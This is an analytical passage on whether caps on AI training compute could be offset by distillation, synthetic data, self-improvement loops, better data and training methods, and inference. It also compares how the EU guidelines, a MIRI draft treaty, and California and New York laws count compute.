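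Training on that much text takes little compute. If an exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, 13 million exchanges would contain 130 billion tokens. Training a student model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, on them once would take about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

It is harder to tell how much MiniMax gained, because the attribution comes from a competitor and a count of exchanges does not measure capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a far larger campaign of over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figure for the gains.

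In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report from company accounts that final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute, compared with 10% at OpenAI and 12% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. A company that distills others' models should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute spending. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but it falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

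Low published training costs can hide what the teacher model contributed. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's quoted figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The advisory's details should be treated with caution, though, because it lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, whose first versions came out months before GPT-5 did.

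Distilling another developer's model mostly helps followers catch up. If every developer is under the same cap, distillation narrows the gap between them without making the best models much more capable. If the teacher model's developer is outside the cap, a capped developer benefits from training compute that it could not have used itself. It can lawfully distil an open model if the licence allows it.

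A leading developer will mostly have to use its own strongest permitted model as the teacher. This meets the conditions for distillation to save compute, because the model already earns money from customers and can teach a family of smaller ones. The smaller models take less compute to run, which frees chips for longer reasoning and more RL rollouts. To improve the strongest model itself, though, the developer needs better training data than that model normally writes.

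### Synthetic training data

Synthetic data is training material that models write, and extra inference compute can improve it. A model can attempt thousands of proofs or programs and keep those that pass a check. Ord suggests in his Forethought article that a model could also write many essay drafts, edit them over several rounds and keep the most original ones with no detectable errors. He estimates that the indexed web still has about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level model needs, but suspects that good text is scarce.

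If a developer keeps a fraction f of the tokens a model writes, the model has to write D/f tokens to leave D for training. For a model with N parameters, this takes 2ND/f FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. Writing therefore takes a third as much compute as training if the developer keeps everything, and 3.3 times as much if the developer keeps one token in ten.

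A capped developer may have enough spare FLOP to generate its training data but too little hardware. In year three of the earlier example, the record run takes 3% of the fleet's yearly output, so generating ten tokens for each one kept would take another 10%. But chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. The split of hardware between generation and training in the RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues implies that a FLOP of generation can occupy about 12 times as much hardware as a FLOP of training. At that ratio, generating the data would take more than the entire fleet for a year. The developer would have to filter less strictly, generate the text with a smaller model, or limit synthetic data to part of the training set.

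### The amplify-and-distil loop

With enough inference compute, a model can become its own teacher. The best-known example is the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero:

1. A network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and so finds better moves than the network would alone.
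3. The network trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game.
4. The improved network guides the next round of search, which then finds better moves again.

The search amplifies the network's ability, and training distils the result back into the network. Within 36 hours the program had passed the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol, and at 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. By the end of a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the search would find. The general method is called iterated distillation and amplification. Thomas Anthony and colleagues arrived at it independently in 2017, as did Paul Christiano, who was working on AI safety.

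Ord imagines a language model using long reasoning in place of search. The model would reason at length about many problems, and the developer would keep the best final answers and train the next model to give them without the reasoning. The process would then repeat with the new model, which starts out more capable.

Almost all the compute in such a loop goes to inference. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the developer keeps one answer in ten. Each accepted answer takes 210,000N FLOP to produce, counting the nine rejected attempts, and 3,000N to train on, so the parameter updates use about 1.4% of the total compute.

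Ruiloba Portilla suggests that this loop might be more worrisome for training limits than longer reasoning in deployed models, which developers have to pay for on every task. If the loop works, the gains stay in the parameters, every user benefits without extra inference, and the next round builds on them. Ord thinks it could lead to explosive growth in capabilities, with each round taking much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs.

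### Evidence that the loop works for language models

So far the public evidence is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla points to smaller models and falling inference costs, which make it cheaper to generate large amounts of reasoning, but concludes that the data are not enough to tell whether any developer is training successive models on reasoning written by earlier ones. Customers' demand for cheap answers would produce the same trends.

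RL already resembles one round of the loop, since it makes the kinds of attempts that a checker approves more likely. Its success is good evidence that models can learn from their own selected outputs, but a developer that uses RL already has part of the loop's benefit. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the distillation step can take little compute, and in one case the student scored 11 points higher than its teacher. But those students still wrote out their solutions, so the results don't show that a model can learn to skip the reasoning.

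AlphaGo Zero gives a reason to doubt that distillation can always replace long reasoning. Even at the end of training, its network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search than with it. The network does a fixed amount of computation per position, much as a language model does per token. A model can learn to produce some results of long reasoning quickly, but others will still need the intermediate steps.

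The loop also depends on telling good answers from bad ones. As with repeated attempts, when correct answers are rare, even occasional mistakes by the checker mean that a large share of the answers it approves will be wrong. The data are therefore worst on the hardest problems, where the developer has most to gain, and the next model learns the errors. A proof checker avoids this problem in mathematics, and good tests reduce it in programming. For essays or business advice, the checker would usually be another model, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

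Repeated training on a model's own outputs can also make each generation's outputs less varied, a problem called model collapse. Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses an unusual method, and the next model learns only from a random sample of 10,000 answers. The sample contains no example of the method 37% of the time, and later models then cannot learn it. If every new model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, the method has a 73% chance of vanishing within five rounds. Developers can counter this by keeping human text in every round and by selecting outputs for variety as well as correctness. Selecting for correctness alone may speed up the loss of variety, because it favors whichever correct method is most common.

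Ord is unsure that the loop would work. It might level off after a few rounds, take years of engineering or need a larger model each time. The cap limits the loop if it needs larger models, because they take more compute to train. But if a model of constant size can keep improving, each round needs only a small amount of training, so a limit on the size of the largest run would do little to slow the loop.

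## Better data and more efficient training methods

A developer at the cap can also get more capability from each training FLOP by improving the data, the network design or the training algorithm. Researchers measure such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss or test score with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. A run's effective compute is its actual FLOP multiplied by its gain over the methods of some reference date. With a gain of 3, the permitted run of 2×10^27 FLOP in year three of the example would be worth 6×10^27 FLOP with today's methods, but only 2×10^27 would count toward a cap on raw FLOP.

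### Better data

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it is junk. The filtering pipeline for DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open dataset, discards pages that are not in English, are repetitive or lack common words such as "the" and "of". It then removes duplicates and keeps the pages that a small classifier rates highly. Only 1 or 2% of the original text remains. The order of the training text also matters, so developers save much of their best text for mid-training.

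Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with the gains from better models. They took one public dataset and one public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Switching both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This is less than the factor of 44 that comes from multiplying the separate gains, so the gains partly overlap.

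Strict filtering helps less as training runs grow, because the supply of good text is limited. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered dataset, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run at the cap's starting level needs about 36 trillion, so it would have to go through the dataset more than nine times, and returns diminish after about four passes.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filtering on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. Large models also learned something from pages whose words were in random order. The researchers extrapolate that training on the whole archive unfiltered could become the best choice at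 around 10^30 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a milder form of the effect in models trained on images and captions, where the strictest filter gave the best results at the smallest compute budget but not at one 20 times larger.

On the old trend, the largest training run would reach 10^30 FLOP in less than five years. Under the cap, it would take more than 16 years, so data filtering would stay useful for much longer.

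Developers can also buy data that the web lacks, such as worked solutions from specialists. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A cap on FLOP does not limit such purchases. It is unclear how much they improve capabilities, and Patel and Han list the value of new high-quality data among the questions they want answered.

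### Architectures and optimisers

Most changes to a network's design bring small efficiency gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with one component changed at a time, and most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network they used as a baseline, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A developer that multiplies the published savings from a dozen techniques will therefore overestimate the total.

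An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while a newer one, Muon, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjusts them together. Several papers claimed that new optimisers halve the compute needed for training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Tuning a single setting in one common recipe could double AdamW's speed. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models of 0.1 billion parameters, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

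Later results are more favourable. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that a modified version needed 2.01 times less. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that in image-generating models Muon's advantage per training step persisted from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. But extra calculation and communication between chips made each step slower, which offset some or all of the gain in training time. A developer under the cap could accept the delay if it had spare chips. Some of the gain is no longer new, however, because Muon-type optimisers are already replacing AdamW, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), which lists DeepSeek-V4 among their users.

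### Lower-precision arithmetic

A multiplication counts as one FLOP whether its numbers are long or short. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean more rounding. Training takes about 6ND operations in any of these formats, but a chip can do them faster when the numbers are shorter, because the circuits are smaller, so more of them fit on the chip, and the numbers take less time to fetch from memory. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 fill 1,620 gigabytes at 32 bits each and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Nvidia's H100 has about twice the peak speed at 8 bits as at 16.

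Developers usually mix number formats, keeping longer ones where rounding would do the most harm. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), this speeds up training with minimal loss of accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a method that reorganises how a model uses a chip's memory, similarly saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP.

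If the cost of each operation halves, an uncapped developer can train with twice as many FLOP for the same money, but a capped developer can only finish the same run sooner and for less money, without improving the model. If rounding harms the model even slightly, a capped developer with idle chips should go back to longer numbers for its largest run. Shorter numbers remain useful for inference, which the cap does not limit.

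### How researchers measure efficiency gains

To measure progress across the whole field, researchers fit a curve to results from many models and ask how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same point. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

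N_eff = N × e^(u(Y − Y_0))

D_eff = D × e^(v(Y − Y_0))

Y is the year of the model, Y_0 is a reference year, and u and v are the fitted growth rates. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate u + v when actual compute stays the same. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites this study for its estimate of a two- to sixfold gain a year.

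Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = k × ln(training compute) + q

where q measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer greatly. The three families separately gave 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

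The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from fitting trend lines to data on past models. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, identified the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far and measured how quickly that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 60×. Scher forecast a 20× decline for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

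### Why the estimates disagree

Trend lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd estimates of gains in training efficiency. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly gain over a year gives a 5^12-fold improvement in efficiency, or more than 200 million-fold.

Scher's method also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing level of capability falls. Distillation can make it fall very quickly, but this mostly helps developers behind the frontier, so the high catch-up figures are a poor guide to how quickly the frontier would advance under a cap.

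Curve-fitting has a different weakness, which is that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit counts some of the benefit of their methods as an effect of compute and underestimates progress in methods. If they use the least compute, the fit overestimates that progress. According to Epoch AI, the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

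*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates training efficiency separately for each major developer, using the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Methods shared across the field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than small developers. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were about 41 times more efficient than those near the bottom.

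Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 result alongside a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3× based on the falling price of running open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the last figure at 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. But the price of running models is weak evidence of how much compute they take to train.

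| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (forecast) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | not given |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
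| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Patel and Han's figure is the lowest partly because they left out expert data, synthetic data and post-training. They also held training compute fixed at a small amount, which would lower the figure if methods work better at larger scale.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

In both studies, Ho and colleagues assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and they warn that this may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing two designs. The LSTM, dominant until about 2017, reads text in order and carries forward a limited memory. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM in these experiments rose from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3×10^16 FLOP.

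Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they put the total gain since 2012 at about 3,360, made up of three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute between parameters and data as the Chinchilla study recommended, rather than by an earlier rule that favoured parameters, was worth 3.7.
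- All the changes whose benefit did not depend on scale were worth 2.6.

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from two old ones whose benefit kept growing.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which older method is used for comparison. In one illustration, mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, they keep a constant twofold advantage, so the yearly improvement is zero. Developers already use Transformers, so today's scaling laws include the growing advantage over LSTMs. A cap would slow algorithmic progress by reducing the benefit of new methods that work best in large runs. It could also delay the discovery of such methods, because they may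 look unimpressive in small tests.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* largely accepts this account. Using an earlier version of the results, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the growing compute frontier but only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. Forethought also thinks the study understates scale dependence, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, while Tian and colleagues predict a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. It concludes that a hard cap on run size would work better than its supporters had assumed, since the compute needed to train a given capability would not keep falling threefold each year. But it adds that larger runs could allow new kinds of improvement, so the past rate may not predict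 the future rate well.

Epoch AI is less convinced, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. The extrapolation therefore covers about five orders of magnitude, and the dependence on scale could change over that range. Capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch thinks better data explains this more easily. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the measured progress came from data, while noting signs that architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more.

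*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers facing a long-term limit might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Developers had little reason to look for such methods while their budgets were growing fivefold a year. The paper agrees that past progress favoured large runs, and describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up with them.

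Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, and conclude that progress could slow significantly if compute growth slows, as it would under the cap. Their figures probably overstate the role of compute. They put the growth in frontier compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 at a factor of nearly 5,000. Llama 2 70B took about 8×10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4×10^27, or eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But even a 500-fold increase would far exceed the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, so compute would probably still be the main cause of the improvement.

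A slowdown in compute investment can also slow the development of better training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending partly on investment in compute. A cap on the largest training run has this effect only to the extent that finding improvements requires runs above the cap.

The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale is strongest for architectures. As training runs grow, the gains from optimisers either stay constant or shrink, and data filtering becomes less useful. A cap would therefore probably slow some kinds of efficiency progress without affecting others.

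### Three years of efficiency gains

In year three of the example, a training run on the old trend would use about 6×10^28 FLOP, 31 times as much as the permitted run. The table shows how much efficiency gains would offset this gap in raw compute. The last column gives the gap in orders of magnitude because each tenfold increase in compute improves capability scores by a roughly similar amount.

| Gain per year | Gain over three years | Effective compute of the permitted run (FLOP) | Share of the gap closed |
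|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 3.9× | 8×10^27 | 39% |
| 2× | 8× | 1.6×10^28 | 60% |
| 3× | 27× | 5×10^28 | 96% |
| 5× | 125× | 2.5×10^29 | 140% |

If training efficiency improved 3× a year, a capped developer's model in year three would be almost as capable as one trained with today's methods and the compute that the old trend would have provided. At 5× a year, it would be well ahead, and in either case the cap would still allow rapid progress. Most of the capability gap caused by the cap would remain only at rates like the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured.

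An uncapped developer would also improve its methods, so a capped developer would narrow the gap only through the extra progress it gets from diverting money and staff to this work. If the uncapped developer gains 3× a year, a capped one gaining 4× would reduce the gap to about 13-fold, and it would need to gain about 9.5× a year to close the gap entirely.

Training methods that help more at larger scale could instead widen the gap between the capped and uncapped developers. In the small experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold as compute rose 30-fold, and 30-fold is very close to the difference in compute between the two developers' runs in year three. A new method with the same pattern would give the uncapped developer about four times the benefit, and the gap in effective compute would grow from 31-fold to about 130-fold.

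## Which substitutes a training-FLOP cap counts and which it misses

How much a developer can rely on these substitutes depends on what the cap counts as training compute. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have defined it in several ways, and the same model's total can differ greatly between definitions.

### Four ways to count

A rule could count:

- the pretraining run alone (the pretraining count)
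- every step that updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and the updates in reinforcement learning (the update count)
- those steps plus the computation that produced the training data, such as rollouts, synthetic text and a teacher's outputs (the generation count)
- all the computation that the finished model depends on, including the training of its teachers (the history count)

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defines the history count in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. He starts from a "compute causal graph", the set of all computations whose results could have changed a model's output. If the training data include another model's text, the graph extends to that model's training, then to the training of any models whose text it was trained on, and so on. It stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. The total excludes trial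 models that people judged and discarded.

In the earlier example, an 8-billion-parameter student learns from Llama 3.1 on a trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 4.8×10^22 FLOP, which is the total under both the pretraining count and the update count. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs raises the total to 8.6×10^23 FLOP. Also adding the teacher's training raises it to 3.9×10^25, about 800 times the student's own training compute.

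For reinforcement learning (RL), the main distinction is between counting only the compute used for updates and also counting the compute used to generate rollouts. Suppose a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP excludes generation, and a developer uses 80% of it for pretraining and 20% for RL updates. If the developer trains on one rollout in ten, generating the rollouts takes more than three times as much compute as the updates. The developer then uses 8.3×10^26 FLOP in total, or 1.7 times the cap.

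An update count also needs a rule for models built from existing ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways, identified in earlier legal research, to get around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model with extra parameters, and using more inference. The first three start from already trained parameters, so an update count covers them fully only if the new model's total includes the FLOP used to train those parameters.

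The table assumes that it does. "Caught" means that the rule counts nearly all the computation behind the extra capability.

| Substitute | Pretraining count | Update count | Generation count | History count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Caught: extra tokens add pretraining FLOP | Caught: same reason | Caught: same reason | Caught: same reason |
| Fine-tuning and continued pretraining | Missed: comes after the run | Caught: updates parameters | Caught: updates parameters | Caught: updates parameters |
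| Reinforcement learning | Missed: comes after the run | Partly: leaves out rollouts | Caught: includes rollouts | Caught: also includes training any judge |
| Synthetic pretraining data | Partly: includes training on the text but not writing it | Partly: same reason | Caught: includes writing the text | Caught: also includes training the writer |
| Distillation during pretraining | Partly: student's training only | Partly: student's training only | Partly: adds the teacher's outputs but not its training | Caught: adds the teacher's training |
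| Amplify-and-distil loop | Missed: comes after the run | Partly: about 1% of the FLOP in the earlier example | Partly: drops earlier rounds if each trains a new model | Caught: includes every round |
| Better human data and filtering | Missed: adds no training FLOP | Missed: same reason | Missed: same reason | Partly: includes filtering but not human work |
| Better training methods | Missed: more capability per FLOP | Missed: same reason | Missed: same reason | Missed: same reason |
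| Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agents | Missed: happens after training | Missed: updates no parameters | Missed: produces answers, not training data | Missed: covers only what went into the model |

A cap that counts only pretraining compute improves most when it is extended to all compute used for weight updates, because it then covers fine-tuning and part of RL. Also counting the compute used to generate samples matters most for RL with heavy filtering and for the amplify-and-distil loop, where weight updates use a small share of the compute.

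### Why inference escapes all four

All four counts measure the compute that went into a model's parameters, so none of them includes inference for customers. Existing thresholds have the same gap. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code attach no obligation to inference.

A developer can train a model below a compute threshold and then use extended inference to reach frontier capability, without the closer scrutiny that the threshold was meant to trigger. Caparelli Piochi calls this a "threshold decoupling gap" in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for ICML 2026. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

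This example does not isolate the effect of inference, because o1 also reasons at length. R1's result is better evidence that good training methods can bring a model to the frontier while keeping its training compute below a threshold. In Caparelli Piochi's other, more relevant example, smaller models using extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger run at standard settings. That size difference is roughly one order of magnitude, similar to the range of the GPQA comparison. In Ansari's illustration, inference reduces the training a capability needs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, a larger reduction than this evidence supports.

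Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses. The proposal does not add inference to the training total. The paper treats distillation as a separate gap, which developers would address by disclosing where their training data came from.

Adding inference to the total would be difficult because the total would then depend partly on how people use the model, as Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A company could comply on the day of release and exceed the limit later, when a customer asked a harder question. Ord suggests still limiting only training, but with a lower limit, perhaps 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Now that reasoning models are routine,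 the lower limit would apply to almost every frontier model, so in practice this would be a stricter training cap.

Aguirre proposes a separate limit on the speed of inference. In his example, training is limited to 10^27 FLOP and inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and repeated self-play. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would need advance approval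 from American and Chinese inspectors and would have to submit its code and data.

The post-training limit is low enough to constrain developers. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL used 6×10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. If DeepSeek trained on every rollout, the updates alone would exceed the limit more than fourfold. The draft also counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The owners of these models could keep running them but could modify them only slightly.

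The draft is less clear about data written by a frozen model, one whose parameters stay fixed. In RL and self-play, the model's attempts are part of the process that optimises its parameters, so the natural reading includes them in the total. If a frozen model writes a dataset before training starts, the writing doesn't optimise any parameters, so it is not a training run on the plain wording.

In the earlier example of the amplify-and-distil loop, generating the data took 70 times as many FLOP as training on it. At that ratio, a round with 10^23 FLOP of updates, the most the draft allows after pretraining, could use 7×10^24 FLOP to generate its data. That is seven times the limit for a whole training run.

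Other provisions reduce this problem. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors could refuse a run whose data came from an unapproved process. The definition of methods excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so using an existing model with longer reasoning would not need approval.

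Monitoring only the chips would not reveal the purpose of the text they generate. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow connections between chips could permit inference while making large-scale training impractical. A frozen model that writes training data is doing inference, so it could run on such chips. To detect this use, inspectors would have to trace the data to the next training run.

The draft is also ambiguous about successive post-training runs. Its operative text bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP but doesn't specify whether to add runs together. Ten runs at the limit would use 10^24 FLOP on one model, though no single run would exceed the limit. The accompanying notes describe the thresholds in terms of the total operations used to train an AI, which supports adding the runs together. The safest wording would require a running total for each model and carry it over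 to any model built from the same parameters.

The current draft would let inspectors reject the later runs and let a technical body lower the thresholds. It also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" those thresholds. These provisions make loose definitions less dangerous. A growth cap that relied only on a formula would need more exact wording, especially since developers would have adopted most of these methods for commercial reasons rather than to get around a limit.

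### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU's counting rules for its 10^25 FLOP threshold are more detailed than MIRI's. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define two counts. For the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, companies count the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, they count the cumulative compute that contributed to its capabilities.

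The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning should apply to RL rollouts, though the guidelines do not mention them. Evaluations do not count, nor do experiments whose only benefit is what researchers learn from them.

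The guidelines also exclude the compute for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. In the Llama example, the student's total is about 8.6×10^23 FLOP if the teacher's outputs are private and 4.8×10^22 if they are public, though the student is equally capable in both cases. A leading developer has a reason not to publish the data, since doing so would help competitors, but a growth cap with this exception would still not count a large source of capability.

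The compute used to train a teacher does not count either, even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. If a developer trains separate specialists and merges their parameters, the guidelines include the compute used to train those parameters, but they exclude it if the developer distils the specialists into one model instead. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues with two subjects, distillation added only 5.2% to the compute already spent on the specialists' RL, so this exception could leave out about 95% of the combined compute. The guidelines also exempt the training of reward models, which score a model's outputs during RL.

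Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor spent 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. If the other 15% was Kimi K2.5's original training, Cursor's additions were about 17 times the threshold.

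The rule is a practical way to exempt small modifications, but it would work less well in a cap. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute used to produce the version it received. The final model has 2.2 times the original training compute, although each modification used less than a third of the compute that came before it. The exemption would not cover a single developer doing the same work, because the guidelines treat all of a developer's later work on its model as part of that model's lifecycle.

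The two texts also differ on number formats. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Operations below 16-bit precision would therefore still count in full, while 32-bit operations would presumably count double, making them less attractive for a capped developer's largest run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that the EU refer simply to "operations", so that the law does not depend on whether a chip uses floating-point or integer arithmetic.

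### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. This is close to an update count in which a new model inherits the compute of the model it started from. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Rollouts arguably count as RL compute, but the law does not settle this.

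*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26-operation threshold, whereas it probably does count under the EU AI Act.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 took a different approach to distillation. It covered a distilled model if its teacher was a frontier model and the student's compute cost more than $5 million, so no one had to add the teacher's FLOP to the student's. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so the original text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current duties.

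Letting a distilled model inherit its teacher's status is much simpler than reconstructing the model's history, and the minimum cost exempts small projects. But New York's version defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Liu and colleagues got very good results using a copy of the student with more RL as the teacher. That teacher is no larger than the student, so their method would not have met the definition.

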